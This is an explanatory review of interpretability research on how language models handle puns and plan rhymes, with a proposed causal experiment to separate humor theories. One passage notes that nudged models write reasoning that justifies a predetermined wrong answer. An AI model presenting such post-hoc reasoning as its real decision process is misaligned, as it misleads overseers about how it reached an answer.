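The experiment shows that changing the earlier jokes in the prompt caused the models to answer differently, but it doesn't show what changed inside them. Neural Mechanics concludes that the largest models have "latent pun awareness", whereas Bau told his students only that the gap was stronger evidence than the first test. The models may instead have continued any of several patterns in the prompt.

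The simplest response to the punning jokes is to end on an odd word, and the 8B model may have done this. After those jokes, its literal answers fell by 12 points, but its puns rose by only 2. The other 10 points went to words that were neither. In the three largest models, the share of such words stayed between 8% and 12%, so these models nearly always replaced the literal word with one that worked as a pun, rather than with just any odd word.

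A more demanding pattern is to end on a word related to the subject of the sentence. "Thinner" is related to the dieter, "reception" to the antennas and "battery" to the iPhone. A model could follow this pattern without representing any double meaning. "Charged with" makes crimes more likely as the next word, "iPhone" makes phone parts more likely, and both make "battery" more likely. If the earlier jokes lead the model to give more weight to the subject, "battery" could become more likely than "assault" just because these two effects add up.

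A control could use endings that fit the subject and are odd in the sentence, but have only one relevant meaning. For example, the dieter would go to the paint store to get "lettuce", and the antennas' wedding would have excellent "television". If the models produced "battery" as often with these lines as with the puns, they would be following an association with the subject. If only the puns had this effect, the models would have to be responding to something about double meanings.

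Two further controls would help. The first replaces the examples with a plain statement that the next sentence is a pun, which leaves no pattern to copy. The second keeps the examples but ends with a sentence that has no obvious pun, such as "The tall visitor was arrested and charged with". A model that looks for a double meaning should find none and write a literal word, while one that copies the oddness of the earlier endings should write something strange.

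The existing literal condition isn't entirely neutral either. Two antennas still get married in it, which may suggest that jokes are welcome. This could explain why the 405B model completed 22% of the puns in that condition, although the project had chosen puns that the models nearly always completed literally on their own.

A model can be both imitating examples and aware of how a pun works. If it infers from two examples that the last word must have two meanings, and then finds such a word for a new sentence, it is imitating the examples but also has a working concept of a pun. The important question is which rule the model learned. The result is most relevant to Raskin's joking mode, because the context makes the models more likely to joke. It provides little evidence about script opposition, since the models never had to state or compare the two meanings.

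### A difference at the final period

Bau also took a first look at the activations. He gave a model the funny and serious versions of each sentence and recorded the vector at the period, after the model had read the whole sentence. He then calculated a pun direction, which is the difference between the average vector for the funny versions and the average for the serious ones. The two groups were furthest apart at around layer 27 and formed visibly separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot.

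A student asked whether the separation might arise only because the last words differed, and Bau agreed that it might. He suspected that words like "thinner" would look ordinary outside the joke, but accepted that showing the model was aware of humor would take more work. He also recommended calculating the direction from half of the jokes and testing it on the other half, and checking whether a model too weak to understand the puns shows the same separation. For now the result is correlational, and it doesn't support one theory over another, because the direction could reflect surprise as easily as two active meanings.

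Four versions of each joke would deal with the student's objection. The sentence could be about an iPhone or a burglar and end in "battery" or "assault", and only one of the four combinations is a pun. If v is the vector at the period, one would calculate

v(iPhone, battery) − v(iPhone, assault) − v(burglar, battery) + v(burglar, assault)

This removes what each word contributes on its own and leaves the effect of combining them. Part of that effect might still come from the ordinary association between phones and batteries, so the researcher would also need to check that the same difference does not appear in serious sentences about phones and their batteries.

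In April 2026 the project's page still listed finding the internal cause as a next step. Northeastern University's *Causal Localization*, the course page with the fruit fly exercise, describes a way to do it. Students add noise to the word vectors of a pun, restore the original activations at one layer and position at a time, and measure how much of the model's response to the pun returns. They then patch the outputs of the attention heads and of the MLPs separately. Northeastern University's *Representation Geometry* suggests checking whether wordplay and situation comedy have different directions. If they do, that would count against a single representation of humor. These pages describe exercises and report no results. Final papers were due on April 22 according to the course schedule (Northeastern University, 2026), but a copy of the schedule from June includes no finding about puns.

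One of the project's planned tests addresses Ritchie's objection that most of what happens in a joke also happens in an ordinary misunderstanding. Researchers would suppress whatever drives the puns and check whether the model can still handle ambiguous words like "bank" in serious text. If it can't, they would have found a mechanism for ambiguity that jokes also use. If the model lost only the puns, the mechanism would be more specific to humor.

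The choice of direction also matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best steers the model towards it. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between the two averages, like the one Bau calculated. If humor behaves the same way, his direction may be better for changing a model's jokes than for recognising them. If a direction that detects puns very well then failed to steer the model, that would be only weak evidence that the model ignores puns.

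*MuVaC* (2026) reports a causal test of sarcasm detection in a model built for the task. The model generates an explanation of a conversation and uses it to decide whether a remark is sarcastic. Replacing the explanation with non-sarcastic content changed the verdict to non-sarcastic, and supplying the correct explanation made detection nearly perfect, so the verdict depends on the explanation, as the designers intended. But a correct explanation more or less contains the answer. The designers also built in the separate explanation stage, so the test gives no reason to think that a general language model has one. Nor does the test distinguish between the theories of humor.

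### One word, two meanings

All humor theories that deal with puns require the model to tell a word's meanings apart. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed this process through the layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They used sentence pairs such as "The dark cloud brings heavy rain" and "The data cloud stores my photos". At each layer, they measured how far apart the two vectors for "cloud" were and how much the next-word predictions from the logit lens differed.

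The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late ones, but the predictions differed most in the final layers. Scott and colleagues conclude that the distinction between the meanings remains but becomes harder to detect with cosine similarity. They connect this to a 2024 finding by Capone and colleagues that models' ratings of the similarity between two uses of a word agreed moderately with people's ratings but only weakly with the models' own vectors.

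This matters for any attempt to repeat Skalicky and Attardo's test of script opposition inside a transformer. The last layers may make the two meanings of "battery" look more alike than the model's predictions suggest, so the middle layers would be a better place to measure. The best middle layer probably depends on the model. Scott and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues (not the group that studied stand-up comedy), which found that the layer that best separates meanings varies between model families.

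To test whether the differences affect the output, Scott and colleagues copied the vector for the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other. They measured the result by

effect = D(swapped‖original) / D(swapped‖other)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, "swapped" is the prediction after the patch, "original" is the sentence's own prediction and "other" is the prediction for the sentence that supplied the vector. The ratio is large when the patch moves the prediction away from the first and close to the second. The researchers report that patches in late layers determined the output, even though the vectors there looked more similar.

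This is causal evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. If one measures the prediction at the patched word, a patch after the last layer has to transfer the whole prediction, because the prediction there depends only on the patched vector. Some of the example sentences also don't suit models that read from left to right. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to "bank", so such a model can't distinguish the two meanings until it reaches "money" or "fishing". Its vectors at "bank" are the same in both sentences, and copying one into the other changes nothing.

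Scott and colleagues also switched off layers one at a time and found that the three models depended on different layers, although they told the meanings apart about equally well. A mechanism for puns in Llama may therefore be in a different place in Qwen.

Each of these sentences has one correct meaning, so they don't test whether a model can keep two meanings at once. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller came closer to testing this with garden-path sentences. In "While the woman ate the pizza", the pizza may be what she ate or the subject of the next clause, as in "the pizza got cold". They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that determine which continuation a model prefers. Most of the active features supported one reading, but some supported the other at the same time. Some features tracked sentence structure, while others reflected cruder cues.

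This is the best causal evidence here that a model can give weight to two readings at once, as script opposition requires. It also fits probabilistic theories, in which readings have degrees of support. It fits less well with a strict version of Suls's model, in which the listener holds one interpretation until it fails and only then looks for another. But the two readings are parses of a sentence, not scripts, and people rarely laugh at garden-path sentences.

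Hanna and Mueller also asked the models questions about the sentences afterwards. The models did not reuse the features that had guided their reading to answer them. If jokes work the same way, a model may explain "battery" correctly using a different mechanism from the one that was active when it read the word. Researchers would then have to study both, because removing the features behind the explanation might leave the model's first response to the joke unchanged.

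## Does a model choose the punchline before it writes the line?

Writing a joke may use different mechanisms from reading one. In the iPhone joke, "iPhone" comes six words before "battery", and a phone is an odd choice of criminal unless the writer already has "battery" in mind. A person would probably notice first that "battery" has two meanings, then look for a subject that contains a battery and an event that leads to a criminal charge. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't write "burglar" first and change it to "iPhone" later.

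Humor theories offer little help with this question because most describe the listener or reader of a finished joke. Suls's flowchart starts when the listener hears the opening, and Raskin's conditions apply to a complete text. Kao's model includes a speaker, but that speaker has a single topic and fills the rest of the sentence with noise, which isn't how puns are written. The clearest accounts of writing come from symbolic programs such as JAPE, which chose the punchline "woolly jumper" before it built the riddle's question.

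A language model could write the iPhone joke in at least three ways:

- "Battery" is active before the first word, and the model chooses both "iPhone" and "arrested" to suit it.
- The model starts with a phone, "battery" becomes active after "iPhone", and the model then writes "arrested" to make room for the criminal meaning.
- The model writes an odd sentence about an arrested phone and finds "battery" only at the last word.

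Neural Mechanics gave the Llama models unfinished puns whose setups the researchers had already written, so the results can't show whether a model chooses a punchline before it writes the line leading up to it. The closest evidence comes from rhyming poetry, where a line also has to lead up to a last word that rhymes.

### A rabbit at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find improvisation, in which features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combine at the last word to produce "rabbit". Their attribution graph suggested a different order:

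1. Features at "it" activate features for rhymes with that sound.
2. The rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, a token of its own, before the model has written any of the second line.
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate others that make the model write the word.

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. They also tried suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

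The model might still have stored the last word and written the rest of the line without regard to it. To check, the researchers made a graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features were also active there and promoted features for comparisons, which "like a" usually introduces. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different middle that suited "habit". This is the most important result for jokes, because a planned punchline would have to influence the setup in the same way.

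In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word made the model end its line on that word 70% of the time. Some of the new lines led naturally to the added word, such as "the path of a lone white rabbit" in a poem about moonlight. Others did not, such as a line about a bot named Claude who "tried to be helpful and green", which no longer rhymes. The 70% therefore measures how often the added word ended the line, not how well the line led up to it. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their substitute model may have lacked the features needed to show planning in the rest, or the original model may not have planned in those cases.

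Anthropic later repeated the carrot couplet experiment on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). The researchers trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit and a "humorous punchline pattern". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", converted both versions of the description back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The descriptions can contain invented details, so the mention of a punchline is only a hint. A researcher could use the same method to look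 for a planned pun.

### Two conditions for planning

A probe can often predict a later word from a model's activations even when the model isn't planning. For example, if a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can easily predict the next few numbers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for latent planning, which is planning in the activations instead of the text. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. When a model completes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", but that representation probably isn't why it writes "is".

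They tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected ending is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". Every model was usually right when the answer was "a". When it was "an", only the largest model, with 14 billion weights, was right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In the 14B model, planning features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed, including in the 4B and 8B models. However, in a similar task about dogs, models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

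This kind of planning looks only one word ahead. The same models planned much less in couplets. The 14B model found a rhyme about 60% of the time, mostly by detecting near the end of the second line that it was about to finish, then retrieving the sound that ended the first. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with features for a different one, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which satisfies the forward condition. To test the backward condition, they removed the last words from lines written with and without this steering, then had the steered model finish them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered lines did not set up the new rhyme any better. In a few couplets, the 14B model did have features for a specific word slightly in advance, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night".

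In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion about 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered each model with the average difference between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line in every model. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every". All the models completed the line with the original rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines led to the old one.

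The steering result is weak evidence of planning, because changing the activation at the first line's last word changes the sound the model has to rhyme with. A model that improvises would follow the new sound too. The gap-filling test is better evidence that the earlier words prepare for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen may have missed this preparation because they left the first line in place, where its rhyme could outweigh the words in between. But the gap-filling test doesn't show how early the preparation begins. One steered line ended "bathed in a golden light", and a model that began preparing for "light" only at "bathed" would pass. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, which mattered mainly towards the end of the line. Planning a few words ahead would be enough for many rhymes, but the iPhone joke requires planning from the third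 word.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter method that can separate planning from improvisation for each feature. To count as planning, a feature must promote the later word when the unembedding matrix is applied to it. Subtracting the feature early must also change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the planned word from the output. A feature that promotes the later word but has an effect only just before that word appears counts as improvisation.

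Given the carrot line, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met the requirements for planning. Features for sounds like "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined at the last word to produce "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to improvise in this way. Yet the same Gemma model did plan in some programming tasks. For example, it wrote a comma because it would need the number 1 later to sort a list by its second item. A model may plan in one kind of text and improvise in another, so finding that it plans rhymes doesn't establish that it plans puns.

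### Information that most models don't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what probes can detect at the line break with what the model uses. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. They then patched activations between first lines ending in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". If the model uses the patched activation, its second line should rhyme with the last word of the line the activation came from. The table shows how often this happened when they patched all layers at once.

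| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The information was also present there in the other models, but they used the rhyme word while writing. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama 70B, one of the other models, is much larger. In Gemma, the effect moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced it to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation there at the best single layer. These figures come from five pairs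 of prompts, though Maar and colleagues had independently found that steering at the line break works well in this model and in Gemma2 9B.

Attempts to reproduce the Claude result on much smaller models show how easily such a test can mislead. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported that steering at a single position changed the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, much as in Claude. In July, Jacopin corrected the paper to say that a single position does matter in these models, but not the same one as in Claude. It was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, instead of the line break. Steering towards a word there can change the output whether or not the model plans.

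In a follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), the prompt ended at the line break, so the model had to write the whole line. Suppressing the natural rhyme and adding a feature for "around" at the line break made Gemma start 703 of 720 lines with that word, as in "Around the town, she went about." The steering was strong enough to change the output, but it changed the next word rather than the rhyme. Jacopin also copied the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, between poems that differed in one rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied. Jacopin concludes that these models show no sign of planning the rhyme, but does not extend that conclusion to Claude.

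If Claude does plan its rhymes, it is using an old idea. JAPE also fixed its ending first and worked backwards, so the "rabbit" features would probably not count as new under Yudkowsky's rules. But Claude can write a suitable line leading to almost any word on almost any subject, which JAPE could not do. These experiments explain only one step of how Claude does this, the step from "rabbit" to "like".

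### How to test for a planned pun

A rhyme needs a line that leads to one word, while a pun needs a setup that supports two meanings. The joke about the crab that never shares its toys because it is "shellfish" would be an easier first test than the iPhone joke. "Shellfish" and "selfish" are different words and probably have separate features, so a researcher could suppress one and leave the other. "Battery" has one spelling, and its features may represent mainly the phone part. The test could go as follows:

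1. Ask the model for a one-sentence pun about an animal, with the pun word at the end. The prompt must not mention crabs, shellfish or selfishness. Nainani and colleagues leave out cases where the planned word is already in the prompt, because the model may simply be responding to it.
2. Collect many of the model's jokes and discard familiar ones. A memorised joke might activate its ending from the start without any planning. (The crab joke stands in here for a new one.)
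3. At the last token of the prompt, look for features that promote either of the two words.
4. Suppress these features at that token only, and have the model write the whole sentence again.
5. Repeat the test at each later token to find out when the plan forms.

| Suppressed before the first word | If the model planned both readings | If it finds the pun at the end |
|---|---|---|
| "Shellfish" | The crab disappears | The setup stays the same |
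| "Selfish" | The refusal to share disappears | The setup stays the same |
| Both words | The model writes a different joke | The setup stays the same |
| Unrelated features | The setup stays the same | The setup stays the same |

The predictions in the middle column rest on the assumption that the model plans the two readings separately. If it represents them as a linked pair, suppressing either could remove the whole joke, which would be the more interesting result because script opposition requires such a link. Losing only the crab would be the weakest result, because "shellfish" features may promote sea creatures even in text without a pun.

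Adding a plan should work as well as removing one. For example, a researcher could add features for "suit", the pun that every Llama model missed in the joke about the tailor's court case, before another model starts to write a pun. If the model plans puns, its sentence should mention both clothes and the law. If it plans only a last word, as it may have done with "helpful and green", a sentence about clothes would be enough to lead up to "suit".

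In the iPhone joke, "iPhone" has the role that "like" had in the couplet. The researcher would suppress "battery" at the end of the prompt, supply "The dangerous", and measure the probability of "iPhone". If the model has already planned "battery", "iPhone" should become less likely, but "burglar" should not. If the plan forms only after the model has chosen a phone, suppressing "battery" at "iPhone" should make "arrested" less likely, and suppressing it earlier should have no effect.

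Steering towards "suit" may just produce a sentence that begins with "Suit", so only sentences that use the word once, at the end, should count. Jacopin found that 38 of Gemma's lines appeared to succeed with steering and 21 without it, but only 4 and 20 remained after excluding lines in which the added word had already appeared before the end. The gap-filling test of Maar and colleagues could then show whether the setup leads to the pun. The researcher would remove the last word and give the setup to the model without steering or any request for a joke. The literal word will usually remain more likely, as "greedy" does in the crab joke for the small Llama models, so it makes more sense to ask whether "shellfish" is more probable after this setup than after setups written with the plan suppressed. The researcher could also calculate Kao's distinctiveness for the setup to check that both meanings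 have support.

Gemma-3-27B is the obvious model to try first, if it can write working puns. Even in that model, failing to find the punchline at the end of the prompt would not rule out planning, because the position that matters for rhymes may not matter for jokes. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the same model plans the answer to a question.

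### When the plan is in the text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if it is in the output and implicit if it is only in the activations. A model might write that "battery" is both a crime and a phone part, list some devices that have one, and then produce the joke. A "battery" feature that is active before the first word of the joke would then be expected, because attention heads can retrieve the word from the reasoning. The simplest causal test is to replace "battery" with "suit" throughout the reasoning. If the joke is then about tailors and courts, the model was following its written plan.

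A model that reasons in writing also has less need to plan within a sentence. It can try an odd setup, fail to find a pun for it and start again, much as the competition systems wrote a dozen or more versions of each joke. Researchers studying latent planning should therefore have the model answer without writing out its reasoning first.

The reasoning still has to arrive at "battery", and finding a word with two usable meanings takes the same kind of search that Raskin's theory leaves out. The text may show only the result of that search. It may also mislead readers about when the model chose the word. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer. The models often wrote reasoning that justified that answer, so it must have influenced the reasoning from the start. Similarly, a model could settle on "battery" at once and then list candidates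 as if it were still choosing. A researcher could test for this by suppressing "battery" at the end of the prompt, before the reasoning begins, and checking whether the list of candidates changes.

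## An experiment to separate the theories, and what would count as a new mechanism

Tests for planning can show when a model chooses "battery", but not what makes it treat the finished sentence as a joke. The theories of humor explain this differently, and some of their explanations conflict. The model may instead have a single signal for "this is a joke" that genre cues switch on, an explanation that needs none of these theories. A phone being arrested is one such cue, because this happens only in jokes. When Jentzsch and Kersting tested ChatGPT, changing a joke's form affected its answers about as much as removing the wordplay, as one would expect if it relied on such a signal.

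| Hypothesis | The two readings after the punchline | What the funniness rating depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Script opposition | Both active and linked | The link between two opposed readings |
| Probabilistic theories | Both active, in proportion to their probability | Graded signals for ambiguity and distinctiveness |
| Belief correction | The mistaken one suppressed | A signal that an earlier belief was false |
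| Benign violation | No prediction | Separate signals for "wrong" and "harmless" |
| Single joke signal | No prediction | One signal, set off by genre cues |

The entry for script opposition follows Attardo's view that the meanings stay in balance in the best puns, because Raskin's conditions don't cover what happens to the first reading.

Research on ambiguity without humor leaves the middle column open. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) report that more than half of the features for each reading of ambiguous garden-path sentences were active in Pythia-70m, a very small model. Manually setting the subject and object features reversed the model's preferred reading, while changing the same number of random features had no effect.

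In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which invented words replaced pairs of real ones. "Structalade", for example, replaced both "structure" and "marmalade". The models' activations showed that they resolved words with unrelated meanings, like this one, to a single meaning in context. They did not resolve words like "papango", which replaced the similar words "mango" and "papaya". If larger models do the same, two active readings at "battery" would differ from how models treat unrelated meanings in ordinary text. The "papango" result also suggests that a vector halfway between two meanings may represent something vague instead of two readings at once.

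Hanna and Mueller also distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. A model can give weight to two readings without recognising that there are two, and they name humor as a use of language that requires recognising the ambiguity. An experiment on jokes therefore has to test whether the model represents both readings and what it does with them.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether the variables inside a network behave like those of a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes three stages. The researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network's behavior, searches for activations that might hold the algorithm's variables, and swaps those activations between runs to see whether the network responds as the algorithm would.

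Their example is a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it first adds x and y, stores the result somewhere, and then adds z. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. The researcher also runs it on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the activation from the place where the first sum should be into the original run. That activation should hold 4 + 5 = 9, so the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. If the activation also carried the third number in a form that the network uses, the output would be 15. A probe could not show whether the network uses that information.

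This swap, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching in which the algorithm predicts exactly what the network should output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs full of words like "every", "some" and "not". A network based on BERT got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. The swaps showed that the BERT-based network partly followed a known logical algorithm for the task, but they found no such structure in the older network. The method can therefore distinguish some networks that follow an algorithm from some that don't.

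It can also be made to succeed when the network doesn't implement the algorithm. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually first apply a mathematical map that gathers it in one place. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one of their experiments, flexible maps applied to untrained language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence. Such a map could make an untrained network appear to implement Raskin's theory, or McGraw and Warren's.

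The best protection is to allow only linear maps and to choose them before seeing the results. This could miss a variable the model stores nonlinearly, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of that in a language model trained on ordinary text. Researchers should also repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, where a theory of humor ought to fail.

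### Three matched sentences

The smallest useful design needs three sentences:

- The joke: "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with battery."
- The assault sentence: "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with assault."
- The boxer sentence: "The dangerous boxer was arrested and charged with battery."

The assault sentence has the same odd suspect but loses the double meaning of "battery". The word "battery" does appear in the boxer sentence, but nothing there gives a reason to think of a phone.

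Comparing the joke with the assault sentence is informative before anybody looks inside the model. The two are identical up to "with", so the model's activations are identical up to that point too, including any joke signal that the arrested phone has set off. If the model finds both sentences equally funny, a single signal is enough to explain its rating. Benign violation theory could also accommodate equal ratings, because a phone accused of assault is as wrong and as harmless as a phone accused of battery. If the joke scores much higher, the last word must matter. ("Charged" may still suggest a socket in the assault sentence, so the gap may be smaller than the theories of puns would otherwise predict.)

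The experiment itself could go as follows:

1. Find a direction for each meaning of "battery" in serious sentences about phones and about violence. Find directions for wrongdoing and for harm in serious news reports. Find a joke direction from other jokes and non-jokes, none of them about phones or crime.
2. Write many such triples about other puns. Use half of them to choose the layer and adjust the directions, and keep the other half for the test.
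3. After each sentence, ask the model either to explain any joke in it or to rate how funny it is from 1 to 7.
4. Swap one component at a time between two sentences, from the last word to the end of the prompt, and record how both answers change.

The rating should be an average weighted by the model's probabilities, Σ r × P(r), where r runs from 1 to 7. If the model gives "4" and "5" a probability of 0.5 each, the rating is 4.5. This average captures small shifts that don't change the most probable answer. A grader who does not know which swap took place should note whether each explanation mentions the phone part, mentions the crime and connects the two.

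Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend dividing the effect of a swap by the largest effect it could have. For a swap from the joke into the boxer sentence, this gives

effect = (R_swapped − R_boxer) / (R_joke − R_boxer)

where R is the rating. The value is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the boxer sentence becomes as funny as the joke. Zhang and Nanda also advise replacing words with similar ones instead of adding noise to them, as the Northeastern exercise does. On a test of factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as word replacement did.

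Matched sentences are hard to write. If a model splits "iPhone" into two tokens but not "boxer", the words after them no longer line up, and the researcher has to choose another noun. Scott and colleagues started with 190 candidate pairs for homonyms, then checked that the words lined up and that the two contexts led to clearly different predictions. Depending on the model, between 66 and 86 pairs were usable for patching.

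### What each hypothesis expects

| Hypothesis | Joke, with the phone reading swapped out | Joke, with the harm of the boxer sentence | Boxer sentence, with the joke signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script opposition | Rating falls | No change | No change |
| Probabilistic theories | Rating falls | No change | No change |
| Belief correction | Rating falls | Falls if the harm is upsetting | No change |
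| Benign violation | Falls only if the pun is the violation | Rating falls | No change |
| Single joke signal | No change | No change | Rating rises |

In the first swap, the researcher replaces the phone-part component at "battery" with its value from the boxer sentence. On every hypothesis that gives the pun a role, the explanation should stop mentioning the phone part and the rating should fall. If the explanation changes this way but the rating stays the same, the model is rating the joke by something other than the pun it explains, which would be the clearest evidence for a separate joke signal. This is a real possibility because in Hanna and Mueller's study, the features that guided Gemma 2's reading of garden-path sentences hardly overlapped with those behind its later answers (0% for one type of sentence and 0.2% for another).

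If neither answer changes, the swap may have failed. "iPhone" is still in the text, so a later layer can retrieve it and restore the phone interpretation. The researcher should then stop the attention heads from reading the vectors at "iPhone" and repeat the swap.

The table doesn't separate script opposition from the probabilistic theories, but weakening the phone reading in steps might. The entropy over the two readings is 1 bit when they are balanced 50:50, 0.88 at 70:30, 0.47 at 90:10 and 0.14 at 98:2. If a graded ambiguity signal determines the rating, the rating should barely move at first and then drop quickly. A sudden drop at one point would suggest instead that the model registers the two readings as either linked or not. Raskin's theory sets no minimum strength for a reading, so it is compatible with almost any curve. This test could therefore support or undermine the probabilistic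 theories but could hardly refute his.

To test benign violation theory, the researcher copies the harm signal from the boxer sentence, in which somebody presumably got hurt, and leaves the wrongdoing signal unchanged. The theory predicts that the model will rate the joke as less funny but explain the pun the same way. If changing one signal always changes the other, the model may have a single scale from good to bad, which would count against the theory's claim that the two judgments are separate.

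The iPhone joke is a poor test of belief correction because it is hard to say which belief was false. Steven Wright's remark about heights and widths would be a fairer test. If the model has to give up its first reading of "heights" to find the remark funny, copying the uncorrected state from before "widths" into the later position should lower its rating of the remark.

One could compare the hypotheses overall by calculating an interchange accuracy for each. Most hypotheses predict that most swaps will change nothing, so a hypothesis could score well just by predicting no effect. Accuracy on the swaps for which a hypothesis predicts a change should therefore be reported separately. Two hypotheses may also have similar scores, because several algorithms can fit the same network, as Sutter and colleagues note.

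### Labels that don't name a cause

The experiment uses directions taken from sentences that the researcher has sorted. Changing a sparse autoencoder feature can have effects that its label, such as "phone parts", does not suggest, so the experiment does not use these features, although their existing labels would make it easier to set up.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature in a small Qwen model labelled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. When the feature was strengthened to the highest setting, none did, although the label implied there would be more. At half that setting, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A similar feature in Gemma 2 made the model speak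 as a collective "we" when steered in the negative direction. The Qwen feature's label was a fair description of when the feature is active, but not of what changing it does.

Changing features one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in the Qwen model that they could suppress individually without spoiling its recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, the model filled both with placeholder words. If several features carry the phone reading of "battery", ablating any one of them might not affect how the model handles the joke, which would wrongly suggest that the reading doesn't matter.

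With the three features suppressed, 7 of 72 texts collapsed into placeholder words, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations by the same amount. This is good evidence that those particular features mattered. A study of puns needs the same control, a range of steering strengths, and a check that the model can still handle unrelated requests. Automatic checks for repetition are not enough, because they missed some outputs with only a third of the normal variety of words.

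### Thirty projects under audit

A well-designed study is of little use if nobody can repeat it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects by running their code as well as reading their reports. AI agents carried out 20 of the projects, ten replicating published work and ten addressing open questions, and people wrote the other ten. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support.

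An AI agent audited the projects, and human experts checked the same ones. They agreed more than 80% of the time. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures the experts identified, and another 51 they had missed.

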